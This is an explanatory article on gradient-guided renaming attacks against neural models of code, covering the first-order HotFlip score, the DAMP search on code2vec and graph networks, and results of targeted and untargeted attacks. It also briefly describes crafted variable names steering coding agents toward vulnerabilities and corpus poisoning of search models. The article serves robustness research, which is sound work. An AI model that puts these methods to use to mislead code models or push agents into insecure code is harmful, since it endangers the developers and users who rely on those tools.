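# Gradient-guided renaming attacks on neural models of code

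## Why renaming a variable can change a model's answer

A neural model of code is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it, such as a function's name, whether the code has a bug, or how well it matches a search query. A renaming attack changes the prediction by changing only identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, parameters, fields and functions. The program still does what it did before. Gradient-guided attacks choose the new names using the model's derivatives, which describe how its output would change if its input changed.

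In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested code2vec, a model that predicts a function's name from its body, on a Java function that sorts an array of integers. code2vec predicted `sort` with 98.54% confidence. They then renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes` at all nine places where it occurs, so that the comparison `array[j] > array[j+1]` became `ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]`. The function still sorts, but code2vec now predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence. They had chosen the label `contains` first and then searched for a variable name that would produce it. Replacing `array` with `mstyleids` changed the prediction to `get` (99.99%), and replacing it with `possiblematches` changed it to `indexOf` (86.99%). The name `possiblematches` hints at a search, but the other two would tell a human reader very little.

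Variable names can influence a model's answer because they are usually good evidence. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained *code2vec* on about 14 million Java methods from popular GitHub projects, where programmers mostly name things well, and listed its dependence on variable names among its limitations. The complete model reached an F1 score of 58.4 (F1 combines precision and recall, here over the words of the predicted method name). F1 fell to 40.6 when they hid the program's structure and left the names and other words, and to 12.3 when they hid identifiers and keywords and left the structure. They hid these inputs only at test time, from a model that had trained with them, so the scores show how heavily this model relies on names, not how much one could predict from structure alone.

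Variable names still affect much newer systems. *NameTrap* (2026) tested whether variable names could steer six coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and edits code on its own) toward security vulnerabilities. Names written for that purpose succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. An AI agent wrote the names without using gradients, so the result is evidence of the weakness but not of how well the gradient method works.

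### What counts as a valid renaming

A renaming is valid if the program behaves the same afterwards, which requires, among other things, changing every occurrence of the variable together. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) use "site" to mean a place that an attack may change, and they count all occurrences of one variable as one site.

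The new name must also differ from every other name in use. Renaming `i` to `j` in the sorting function would merge its two loop counters. A Java compiler rejects that program, but in a more permissive language such a program may run and compute something else. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, require that the program's syntax tree keep its structure and that distinct identifiers receive distinct new names. The second rule is necessary because merging two variables can leave the tree's structure unchanged.

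Finally, the new name has to be a legal identifier. A model's vocabulary also contains keywords such as `for`, numbers such as `7`, and punctuation, none of which can be a variable name. Wang and colleagues therefore search only among tokens that can form part of an identifier.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) states that consistent renaming "typically" leaves a program's logic and data flow unchanged. The qualifier is needed because if other files use a field, or callers pass a Python or C# parameter by name, the name has to be changed there too. Local variables and Java parameters don't have this problem. However, in one C# example, Yefet and colleagues rename a parameter of a public constructor from `requestedTypes` to `chzuzb`, which would break any caller that passes it by name.

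Anyone who opens the file can still see a new name such as `ttypes`. Attacks on image classifiers can change pixels by amounts too small to see, but code has no counterpart to that, as Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues point out in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020). Researchers instead keep an attack small by limiting the number of names it changes. Yefet and colleagues allow one variable, and Srikant and colleagues allow up to a fixed number of sites, *k*.

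### The models under attack

code2vec starts from the abstract syntax tree, the tree that a parser builds from a program. Its inner nodes are statements and expressions, and its leaves are names, constants and the like. The model collects paths between pairs of leaves. The statement `x = 7;` yields a path from the leaf `x` up to the assignment and down to the leaf `7`. For the path and for each of its two leaves the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. It merges these into one vector $\tilde{c}_i$ per path and takes a weighted average over the whole function:

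$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and the model learns in training which paths should get large weights. It then compares $v$ with an embedding for each function name in its vocabulary and returns the best match. A variable sits at the end of many paths, so renaming it changes many terms of the sum at once. Each complete name also has its own embedding, so code2vec treats `newArray` and `oldArray` as different symbols even though they share most of their letters.

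In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) turned programs into graphs and applied a gated graph neural network to them. The nodes are the program's tokens and the nodes of its syntax tree. Some edges follow the syntax, while others link a use of a variable to the places where the program may last have read it or written to it. Each token starts with a vector built from its name and type, and over eight rounds every node updates its vector with messages from its neighbours. In one task, called variable misuse, the network must fill a blank with the right variable from those that would compile there. It was right 85.5% of the time. Information travels along the edges, so a misleading name can be far from the blank. In one C# example, Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method, and the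 network filled the blank with `SourceType` where `DestinationType` belonged. Both have the same type, so the code would compile and contain a bug.

Sequence-to-sequence models treat a program as a plain sequence of tokens and produce another sequence, such as the words of a function name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used one built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which carry a running state from token to token, in this case both forward and backward.

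code2vec, graph networks and sequence-to-sequence models were the targets of the attacks published between 2019 and 2021. They are not current practice. Results on them are good evidence about how the attacks work, and much weaker evidence about the tools that programmers use now.

CodeBERT is closer to those tools. It is a transformer, a network in which the vector for each token draws directly on the vectors of the other tokens. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) places it among the models that researchers first train on large collections of code and then fine-tune for a particular task. The first stage is often masked-token training, in which the model guesses hidden tokens from the tokens around them. Sensible names make the guessing easier, so this training also rewards reliance on names. General-purpose large language models, which the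 paper treats as a separate group, train on many kinds of text besides code and can do a wide range of tasks without fine-tuning.

A code search tool may have to rank millions of snippets, and Wang and colleagues note that running a large language model over all of them often takes too much computation. The tool can instead use an embedding model, which turns the query and each snippet into vectors in one shared space, and rank snippets by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It can compute the snippets' vectors in advance. An attacker tries to raise the similarity between a chosen snippet and a chosen query, since there is no label to flip.

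### Loss, gradients and the attacker's goal

Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For code2vec the loss on one function is

$$L = -\log q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct name $y$. In the sorting example $q(\text{sort})$ is 0.9854 at first, so the loss is about 0.015 (with natural logarithms). After the renaming, `contains` has 99.97%, which leaves at most 0.03% for `sort`, and the loss is above 8.

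The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, which measure how fast the loss changes as each number in some part of the computation changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. A name can't be changed gradually, for example by moving `array` one percent of the way toward `ttypes`, but its embedding consists of numbers, so an attacker can use the gradient to rank possible replacements.

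An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so it looks for names that raise the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, so it looks for names that lower the loss on that label. *Security of Language Models for Code*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), draws the same distinction. How much it matters depends on the number of possible answers. Srikant and colleagues mention an attacker who wants a malware detector to classify a malicious program as benign. If "malicious" and "benign" are the only labels, the two goals are the same. code2vec chooses among about 200,000 function names, so a targeted attack on it has a much stricter goal than an untargeted one.

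The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack changes. Robustness is the share that survives. For targeted attacks, Yefet and colleagues also count a prediction as surviving if it changes to a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. Srikant and colleagues count the output tokens that the attack turns from right to wrong instead of whole predictions, so an attack that changes one word of a two-word function name gets half credit. Wang and colleagues report changes in similarity and in search rank. Percentages from these studies therefore can't be compared directly.

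### How much the attacker can see

An attacker who has the target model's weights can compute its gradients directly. This is a white-box attack, and it is realistic against any model whose weights are public.

An attacker without the target model's weights can use a transfer attack, which computes the new names on a different model, the surrogate, and uses them unchanged on the target. Wang and colleagues use the small model CodeT5+ as one of their surrogates and test the resulting code on closed systems such as Voyage-code-3, a commercial embedding model, and Gemini-3.1-Pro. An attacker who has no suitable surrogate may be able to make one. Yefet and colleagues describe the option of querying the target and training an imitation on its answers to serve as the surrogate.

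A black-box attack uses only the target's outputs. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes a recent one, a greedy search that substitutes identifiers and checks whether the attack score improves. The search keeps a substitution even if it doesn't help, in case it helps when combined with later ones, and stops after a set number of failures in a row.

Papers don't use these terms uniformly. Yefet and colleagues call their method white-box even when the attacker has only a similar model, which is a transfer attack by the definitions above. Access is also separate from method, since an attacker who has all the model's weights can still ignore the gradients and search by trial and error. To measure the gain from either better access or the use of gradients, researchers have to hold the other fixed.

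### Two choices and too many programs

Every renaming attack has to choose which names to change and what to change them to. Srikant and colleagues call these problems site selection and site perturbation. Site selection can be as crude as picking a variable at random.

Trying every combination of names would take too long. A program with *n* names and a vocabulary of *V* candidates has about $V^n$ renamed versions (slightly fewer, because the new names must differ from each other). Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this point about a function's arguments, and their models use an input vocabulary of 15,000 tokens. The sorting function has five variables (`array`, `swapped`, `i`, `j` and `temp`), so 15,000 candidates for each would give about $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ programs. Alon and colleagues report that code2vec makes roughly a thousand predictions a second. At that speed, the full search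 would take about 24 billion years.

The number of programs explodes only when the attacker renames several variables at once. Changing only one variable gives 15,000 programs, which take 15 seconds to test at the same speed, and trying each of the five variables separately takes a little over a minute. Brute force on a single variable is therefore slow but possible against a small model with a fixed list of names. It is much less practical when each prediction takes a lot of compute, or when the model builds names out of smaller pieces, since there are about eight billion strings of seven lowercase letters like `scsqbhj`. Gradients let an attacker skip most of these trials, because one gradient computation gives an estimate for every candidate in the vocabulary.

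## Ranking every candidate name with one gradient

A model processes a name by first looking up its embedding, and the estimates come from this lookup. code2vec keeps its embeddings in a table $E$, with one row for each of the $V$ names in its vocabulary, and uses a name's index, or row number, to find its row. If `array` had index 512, the model would copy row 512 into the rest of its computation.

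Differentiating the loss with respect to the index is useless. The index is a whole number, and moving it slightly, say from 512 to 512.01, doesn't select a different row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, as Yefet and colleagues point out. Moving it to 513 would change the loss, but the numbering is arbitrary, so knowing the effect of name 513 doesn't help predict the effect of name 514.

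The way around this is to write the lookup as a multiplication. Let $v$ be the one-hot vector for `array`, a list of $V$ numbers with a 1 in position 512 and 0 everywhere else. Then the embedding of `array` is

$$e = E^\top v$$

The 1 keeps row 512 and the zeros remove every other row, so the model computes the same result as before. Software normally skips the multiplication because copying one row is faster, but Yefet and colleagues and Ramakrishnan and colleagues restore it for their attacks. Unlike an index, an entry of $v$ can be fractional. For example, a vector with 0.99 at `array` and 0.01 at `ttypes` produces a blend of the two embeddings. No program contains such a blend, but the model can still compute a loss for it, so the loss has a useful derivative with respect to every entry of $v$.

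### The first-order score

Write $e$ for the embedding of the current name and $e'$ for the embedding of a candidate. The current name usually enters the computation at several places. At each place $i$, the gradient computation gives a vector $g_i$, which holds one derivative for each number in the embedding. A valid renaming changes all occurrences together, so the attacker adds these vectors up:

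$$g = \sum_i g_i$$

Now suppose the entry of $v$ for some name $w$ rises by a tiny amount. That adds the same tiny amount of $e_w$, the embedding of $w$, at every place, so the loss changes at the rate $e_w \cdot g$. Collecting these rates for the whole vocabulary gives

$$\nabla_v L = E g$$

This is the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, and it has one entry per name. Renaming a variable lowers the old name's entry in $v$ from 1 to 0 and raises the new name's entry from 0 to 1. The predicted change in loss is therefore the new name's entry in $Eg$ minus the old name's entry:

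$$s(e') = e' \cdot g - e \cdot g = (e' - e) \cdot g$$

To compute this first-order score for every candidate, the attacker runs the program through the model once, backpropagates once from the loss to the embeddings, and multiplies $E$ by $g$. The attacker then discards every entry that isn't a valid new name and picks the best-scoring name from the rest.

The sum $g$ should cover exactly the places that the renaming will change. Code2vec uses a variable's embedding once for every path that ends at the variable, so the sum for `array` has many more than nine terms, although the name occurs nine times in the source code. The same token can also appear where the attacker isn't renaming anything, so Wang and colleagues leave out positions where it is a keyword or belongs to another identifier.

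*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method to attack classifiers of English text. It represents a swap as a vector with −1 at the old symbol and +1 at the new one. The derivative of the loss in that direction is the difference between two of the entries above. The main classifier it attacked read text one character at a time. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

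They also tried replacing whole words, with much less success. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes its meaning, so they required replacements to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, among other restrictions. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had originally got right. Renaming a local variable doesn't have this problem, because any legal, unused name leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The attacker can therefore search nearly the whole vocabulary, so the method suits code better than the text it was invented for.

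The multiplication takes little computation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the same score on translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 words. One of these models had embeddings of 300 numbers, so scoring every word at one position takes 12 million multiplications. They note that this takes no more computation than scoring the possible output words, which the model has to do anyway. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that the multiplication took less computation than a single run of any model they considered.

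The method needs a fixed table of input embeddings. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models built on ELMo, which gives the same word a different vector in each sentence, so there was no table of word vectors to multiply by the gradient. They instead scored individual characters, whose embeddings don't depend on context. The same approach works for code models that build names from smaller pieces.

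The formula has hardly changed since 2017. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a language model's reasoning text to look for token swaps that would make the text less useful for training a copy of the model.

### Which sign to use

An untargeted attack picks the name with the largest score. A targeted attack computes $L$ for the chosen wrong label instead and picks the name with the most negative score. In code search, the attack replaces the loss with similarity to the query and picks the name with the largest score.

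Yefet and colleagues write the same choice as a step of gradient descent or ascent on the one-hot vector:

$$v' = v - \eta \nabla_v L(y_{\text{bad}}) \quad \text{(targeted)}, \qquad v' = v + \eta \nabla_v L(y) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $y_{\text{bad}}$ is the chosen wrong label, and $\eta$ is the step size. The attack then picks the name with the largest entry in $v'$. The paper calls $v'$ a distribution over names, although its entries can be negative and needn't sum to 1.

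The step size $\eta$ doesn't affect which new name ranks first, because all the new names start at 0 and their order depends only on the gradient. The old name starts at 1, so a new name overtakes it only if the predicted improvement is greater than $1/\eta$. With a very small step, the old name still has the largest entry and the name doesn't change. An attacker can avoid this by using a large step or excluding the old name.

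### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the vocabulary has four names, and the attack is untargeted. The current name is `array`, and the summed gradient is $g = (-0.3, 0.8)$. Suppose also that the true loss, for a name with embedding $(x, y)$, is

$$L = -0.3x + 0.8y - 0.5y^2$$

plus a constant, which cancels when comparing names. At `array`, where $y = 0$, this function has exactly the gradient $g$.

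| Name | Embedding | Entry in $Eg$ | First-order score | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (1, 0) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| `items` | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| `ttypes` | (−1, 2) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| `buf` | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

For `ttypes`, the difference from `array` is $(-2, 2)$, so the score is $(-2)(-0.3) + (2)(0.8) = 2.2$. This is by far the highest score, so the attacker would choose `ttypes`. But `ttypes` actually raises the loss by only 0.20, while `items` would have raised it by 0.36.

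The score correctly predicts that `items` and `ttypes` raise the loss and that `buf` lowers it, but it puts the top two in the wrong order. The attacker can correct this by running both versions of the program through the model and keeping the one with the higher loss. If $L$ had been the loss on a label the attacker wanted, `buf` would have been the right choice because it lowers the loss.

The score is therefore best used to shortlist names. With a vocabulary of 15,000 names, testing the top 20 takes one gradient computation and 20 predictions, while testing every name takes 15,000 predictions. Yefet and colleagues also test several top names, and how many they test is a setting of their search. Wallace and colleagues, who looked for short strings of words that change a classifier's answer on any input, report that testing more of the top candidates greatly improved their results. They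 tested 20 candidates per position against a sentiment classifier and 100 against the language model GPT-2.

Computing the gradient is only worthwhile if it gives a better shortlist than random choice. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared gradient and random shortlists in attacks on three search models that match questions to text passages. Both attacks listed replacement tokens for one position, tested them, and kept the best if it helped; the only important difference was how the list was chosen. The gradient lists did more damage to the search results than random lists of the same size or larger.

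### Why long embeddings and large steps cause errors

The full change in loss is

$$L(e') - L(e) = (e' - e) \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}(e' - e)^\top H (e' - e) + \dots$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The first-order score keeps only the first term. If the distance between the two embeddings doubles, the first term doubles but the second quadruples, so the score becomes less reliable the further away the new name is. In the example the second term is $-0.5$ times the square of the change in $y$. It is only −0.18 for `items` but −2.0 for `ttypes`, which wipes out most of the predicted 2.2.

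An attack on images can stay in the range where the first term dominates by changing each pixel very slightly, but a renaming attack has to move the full distance from one name's embedding to another's at every occurrence of the name. Changing the embedding at nine places instead of one moves the input three times as far, because the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

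Long embeddings make this worse. The entry of $Eg$ for a name is

$$e' \cdot g = \|e'\| \, \|g\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. Of two embeddings that point in the same favourable direction, the longer one always scores higher, even if it lies far outside the range where the estimate is any good. In the example, `ttypes` has length 2.24 and the other three names have length 1. Its direction is nearly perfect. An embedding in the same direction with length 1 would have raised the loss by 0.75, more than any real candidate, but `ttypes` overshoots. The one-hot vectors give no hint of this, because every swap is equally long when measured in $v$.

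A long embedding's high score is partly justified, however. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2020) studied code2seq, a relative of code2vec that also predicts method names, and found that tokens with longer embeddings had more effect on its predictions when used as variable names. Testing the shortlist is therefore better than excluding long embeddings.

### Moving the embedding and taking the nearest name

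Yefet and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't use one-hot vectors. The attacker moves the embedding itself a short way along the gradient, to $e + \alpha g$ in an untargeted attack, where $\alpha$ is the step size. This point is almost never the embedding of a real name, so the attacker picks the name whose embedding is closest. Yefet and colleagues object that this name isn't guaranteed to be the best choice.

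The two methods are more closely related than they look. The squared distance from the moved point to a candidate is

$$\|e' - e - \alpha g\|^2 = \|e' - e\|^2 - 2\alpha (e' - e) \cdot g + \alpha^2 \|g\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. Dividing the rest by $-2\alpha$ shows that the nearest name is the one that maximises

$$(e' - e) \cdot g - \frac{\|e' - e\|^2}{2\alpha}$$

This is the first-order score minus a penalty for distance. The penalty shrinks as the step grows, until the two methods agree. When the step is small enough, the penalty outweighs the first-order score and the nearest name is the old one.

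In the worked example, the attack stays at `array` for any step below about 0.37, moves to `items` for steps between 0.37 and 2.29, and moves to `ttypes` beyond that. A step in the middle range finds the better name because the penalty happens to compensate for the missing second term. But the attacker doesn't know this range in advance, and it would be different for another program.

Wallace and colleagues tried both methods, then used the plain first-order score in all their experiments because it reached good results in fewer steps. However, they had run the nearest-name method with small steps, which, according to the formula, tend to leave the current choice unchanged. Their result is a good reason to use the score by default, but it doesn't show that a distance penalty is useless.

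Michel and colleagues tested a stricter limit on distance, allowing only the ten words nearest to the original. They did this mainly to preserve the sentence's meaning, though they note that the first-order estimate should also hold better at short range. The limit weakened the attack in all twelve combinations of language and model they tried. For one French–English model, a single swap reduced the translation's quality score by 25.6% without the limit and by 15.2% with it. So distant words include many of the most damaging replacements, even though their scores are less reliable.

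### How closely the score matches real changes

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, measured the error in the gradient estimate. They applied the best-scoring character swap to every word of each sentence in a German test set, then compared the sum of the predicted changes in loss with the real change. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order. The predictions varied less than the real changes did, but the researchers concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking.

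That conclusion needs some caution because the correlation is between totals for different sentences, whereas an attacker compares candidates for the same place. Longer sentences have more swaps and more words to mistranslate, so both totals probably grow with length, which would raise the correlation.

*HotFlip*'s formula estimated the size of loss changes less accurately in *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), which used it to find word swaps that lower a sentiment classifier's loss. The estimates generally had the right sign. For an untrained network, the predicted change was −0.0004 and the real one was −0.0098, about 25 times as large. For a network that had learned to rely on a planted hint, one set of swaps had a predicted change of −0.0012 and a real change of −0.3675, about 300 times as large. Another set had a predicted change more than 30 times that of the first, −0.0379, but nearly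 the same real change, −0.4191.

These predictions were too small, whereas the prediction for `ttypes` in the worked example was too large. One common cause of small predictions is a confident model. code2vec computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The derivative of the loss $-\log q(y)$ with respect to the correct label's raw score is $q(y) - 1$, which is only −0.0146 for the sorting function, where `sort` has a probability of 98.54%. Every untargeted score for that function therefore starts out tiny, even though renaming to `ttypes` raised the loss above 8.

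This shrinks all the candidates' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. But it makes untargeted scores unreliable as forecasts, and low scores don't show that a program is safe. A targeted attack, by contrast, starts with a large gradient, because the probability of `contains` is close to 0 at first and the corresponding derivative is therefore close to −1.

### Changing several names at once

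If the attacker renames two variables, the first-order estimate for the pair is the sum of the two scores, because the variables occupy different positions in the input. Wang and colleagues therefore choose each replacement separately, which avoids a search over combinations. In the real model, however, the replacements can interact.

Take a case in which $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the attacker has renamed the first and second variable, and 0 otherwise, and the change in loss is

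$$a + b - 2ab$$

Suppose two renamings each raise the loss by 1 on their own, but making both leaves it unchanged. The gradient computed before any renaming gives each a score of 1, for a predicted total increase of 2. Something similar can happen in code2vec because its attention weights must sum to 1. Two new names that would each receive a large weight alone must split it when they appear together.

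The usual solution is to make one change, then compute a new gradient before choosing the next. In the example, the second variable's score falls from 1 to −1 once the attacker has renamed the first, so the attacker knows to stop. *HotFlip* works this way and adds a beam search, which keeps several of the best partly changed texts at each stage. The number of gradient computations is proportional to the number of changes times the number of texts kept. With a limit of 10% of the characters, the beam search fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Keeping only one text at each stage worked less well, especially when only high-confidence errors counted.

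In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked each partly changed sentence in the beam search by its measured loss so far plus the estimate for the next change. This worked better than adding up estimates along the whole path. Training required huge numbers of altered sentences, so for that they accepted a cruder method and changed every word at once using a single gradient.

Wang and colleagues also change many names from one gradient, but they then measure how similar the resulting snippet is to the query. They repeat this for five rounds and keep the best version, which is the original if no change helped. When they kept the latest version instead, the average similarity stopped improving after three rounds and began to fluctuate.

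## Repeated renaming steps on code2vec and graph networks

Yefet and colleagues built the first-order score into a complete attack called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). It renames one variable and, if the model doesn't give the answer the attacker wants, computes a new gradient and renames the same variable again. They tested it on code2vec and two graph networks. To their knowledge, nobody had attacked models of high-level code with adversarial examples before. Researchers were still using DAMP in 2025 to attack a code search model.

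### How the search works

DAMP starts with a program that the model gets right and one variable in that program. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the variable's one-hot vector, score the candidate names, and take the best *k*.
2. Make *k* copies of the program, rename the variable to a different one of these names in each copy, and run the model on all of them. Stop if one gives the wanted answer.
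3. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with each of the copies, until the search reaches a fixed depth *d*.

A search of width $k$ and depth $d$ tests at most $k + k^2 + \dots + k^d$ renamed programs and computes at most $1 + k + \dots + k^{d-1}$ gradients. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both width and depth to 2, which allows six renamed programs and three gradients. Their released code uses the same values by default and limits the attack to 100,000 of the model's 1.3 million names. Six tests is very few, since testing all 100,000 names on one variable would take code2vec about 100 seconds.

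Every step renames the same variable, so taking more steps doesn't make the attack any more visible. If `array` becomes `items` and then `ttypes`, the final program differs from the original only in using `ttypes` in place of `array`.

The worked example with four names shows why the width matters. Suppose the model's answer changes once the loss has risen by 0.3. The first gradient ranks `ttypes` first and `items` second. With a width of 1, the attack tries only `ttypes`, which raises the loss by 0.20, not enough to change the answer. The new gradient at `ttypes` is $(-0.3, -1.2)$. Its second number is negative because `ttypes` overshot the point where the loss is highest. The best-scoring name is now `buf`, with a score of 3.3, but renaming the variable to `buf` leaves the loss 1.0 below where it started. With a width of 2, the attack also tries `items` in the first round, which raises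 the loss by 0.36 and changes the answer.

Depth helps when every name on the first shortlist fails. One of those names may still be closer to a name that works, and the gradient computed there may rank the working name correctly when the original gradient didn't. Yefet and colleagues report that one step is enough for some programs and that others need several.

### How DAMP picks the variable

In the code2vec experiments, Yefet and colleagues picked the variable at random, "for the sake of simplicity". They note that an attacker could instead try every variable until one works.

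Yefet and colleagues later summarised the work on a web page, which describes a different procedure in which DAMP computes the gradient for each variable's embedding, starts with the variable whose gradient is largest, and typically needs two to four renamings. The paper is the better guide to how they got their results. The instructions for the released code explain how to set the depth, the width and the target label, but don't mention ranking variables. The web page also gives an attack success rate of around 60% against a code2vec model trained to resist DAMP, while the paper's figure is 31.2%.

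The code2vec results measure how well the gradient chooses a new name for a randomly picked variable. An attacker who tried every variable would succeed at least as often, since that variable would be among them.

### Untargeted attacks on code2vec

Yefet and colleagues took their test programs from Java-large, a collection of about 16 million Java methods from 9,500 popular GitHub projects. They used 300 of those projects for testing, and kept only the functions that code2vec named correctly and that had at least one variable or parameter to rename.

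With the same number of trials, DAMP's untargeted attack changed more of code2vec's correct predictions than two baselines that choose names without gradients. Only 6.00% of the correct predictions survived DAMP, compared with 34.10% when names were picked at random from the training vocabulary. The other baseline, TFIDF, uses counts of how often variable names and function names occur together in the training data, and 53.53% survived it.

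Random names had therefore already changed 65.9% of the predictions. An attacker can do this without the model's weights, as long as they can see whether the prediction has changed. Using the gradient changed most of the predictions that random names didn't, which cut the share left unchanged by a factor of almost six. Random search is at its greatest disadvantage with so few trials. It would change more predictions with hundreds of trials, which are feasible on code2vec, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap would remain.

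It is odd that TFIDF did worse than random names. For a wrong label $y_{\text{bad}}$, it picks the name $v$ that maximises

$$\frac{\#(y_{\text{bad}}, v)}{\#(v)}$$

where $\#(v)$ is the number of times the name occurs in the training data and $\#(y_{\text{bad}}, v)$ is the number of times it occurs in functions called $y_{\text{bad}}$. The formula needs a label to aim at, which an untargeted attack doesn't have. It also favours rare names. A name that occurs once in the whole training set gets the highest possible score, 1, for the function in which it occurs, but a single occurrence gives code2vec little chance to learn anything from it. Either of these could explain the weak result, though nobody has tested them.

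### Targeted attacks on code2vec

The "up to 89%" success rate for targeted attacks in the paper's abstract is the result for `mergeFrom`, the label with the highest rate of the ten tested. Yefet and colleagues drew the ten at random from labels that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data, so even the average over them applies only to common function names.

CopyTarget, a baseline for targeted attacks, renames the variable to the target label. To get the answer `contains`, for example, it renames the variable to `contains`. The table gives the share of correct predictions that each attack changed to the target label.

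| Target label | DAMP (%) | TFIDF (%) | CopyTarget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 89.6 | 91.0 | 27.2 |
| `init` | 51.6 | 25.7 | 15.5 |
| `run` | 48.5 | 59.1 | 4.9 |
| `load` | 44.4 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| `remove` | 36.9 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| `add` | 31.4 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| `value` | 23.3 | 28.2 | 0.2 |
| `size` | 21.7 | 22.1 | 0.5 |
| `isEmpty` | 21.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| `clear` | 17.2 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
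| Mean | 38.5 | 28.2 | 10.6 |

The mean for DAMP is 38.5%, less than half the headline figure. Without `mergeFrom` it would be 32.9%. This is still high for an attack that has to make the model predict one specific label out of about 200,000 by renaming one randomly picked variable.

TFIDF does better than DAMP on four of the ten labels, including `mergeFrom`. Its lead is under two points for `mergeFrom` and `size`, about five for `value` and almost eleven for `run`. DAMP leads on the other six by six to thirty points. Choosing a name with TFIDF requires the training data but not the model. The training data was public code from GitHub, so an attacker without the weights could have used this method. The training data can therefore provide much of what a targeted attack gets from the weights, though how much varies greatly with the label.

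DAMP does better partly because the gradient takes the rest of the function into account, whereas the TFIDF formula ranks the names for a given target in the same order for every program. In the paper's examples for the target `contains`, DAMP chose a different name for each function. In the sorting function, it renamed `array` to `ttypes`. In a function that escapes special characters in a string, it renamed `txt` to `expres`, and code2vec predicted `contains` with 94.99% confidence. In a function that counts matching strings, it renamed `target` to `thisentry`, and the confidence was 99.99%.

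Other names seem to be tied to one label wherever they appear. DAMP found `upperhexdigits` for the target `escape` in two unrelated functions, one that sorts an array and one that searches a list for an object. In the training data, the name probably occurs mainly in functions that escape characters. Counting can find such names as easily as a gradient, and a name of this kind would explain why both methods reach about 90% on `mergeFrom`.

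The weak results for CopyTarget show that a name's meaning to a human reader is a poor guide to its effect on code2vec's prediction. Naming a variable `size` almost never makes code2vec predict `size`. This makes some sense, because a function called `size` has no particular reason to contain a variable with the same name. The prediction depends on which names appeared inside such functions in training.

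### Naming an unused variable

DAMP can also attack a program without changing its existing names. The attacker declares an unused variable with a random name, then runs the same search on that name. In the sorting function, adding `int upperhexdigits;` changed code2vec's prediction from `sort` to `escape`, with 100% confidence.

In the untargeted version, 21.83% of correct predictions stayed correct, compared with 54.90% for random names and 84.00% for TFIDF. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often than with renaming. Averaged over the same ten labels, DAMP succeeded on 17.2% of predictions, TFIDF on 12.4% and CopyTarget on 0.7%. Yefet and colleagues suggest that an unused variable has less effect because it appears in only a small part of the code, while an existing variable usually appears in several places. This fits how code2vec works, since fewer paths end at a variable that occurs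 once.

They consider the variant harder to notice because the original lines don't change. They also argue that a defender can't strip out all dead code, since no algorithm can detect all unreachable code. But an algorithm can easily find a local variable that is declared and never used, and many compilers and editors warn about it. For the argument to apply, an attacker would need to disguise the variable by adding some pointless use of it.

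A few of these declarations worked on more than one program. Code2vec had predicted the name `reverseArray` for one function (with 77.34% confidence) and `indexOf` for another (86.99%). Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to either one changed the prediction to `sort`, with 100% confidence. Yefet and colleagues compare this to the adversarial patch, an image that makes a classifier give the same wrong label to almost any photo containing it. In general, though, a name found for one program didn't work on another.

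### Attacking graph networks one character at a time

The other two targets were a gated graph neural network (GGNN) like the one Allamanis and colleagues used, and GNN-FiLM, a newer graph network by Marc Brockschmidt. The message that one node sends to another depends only on the sender in a GGNN, but also on the receiver in GNN-FiLM.

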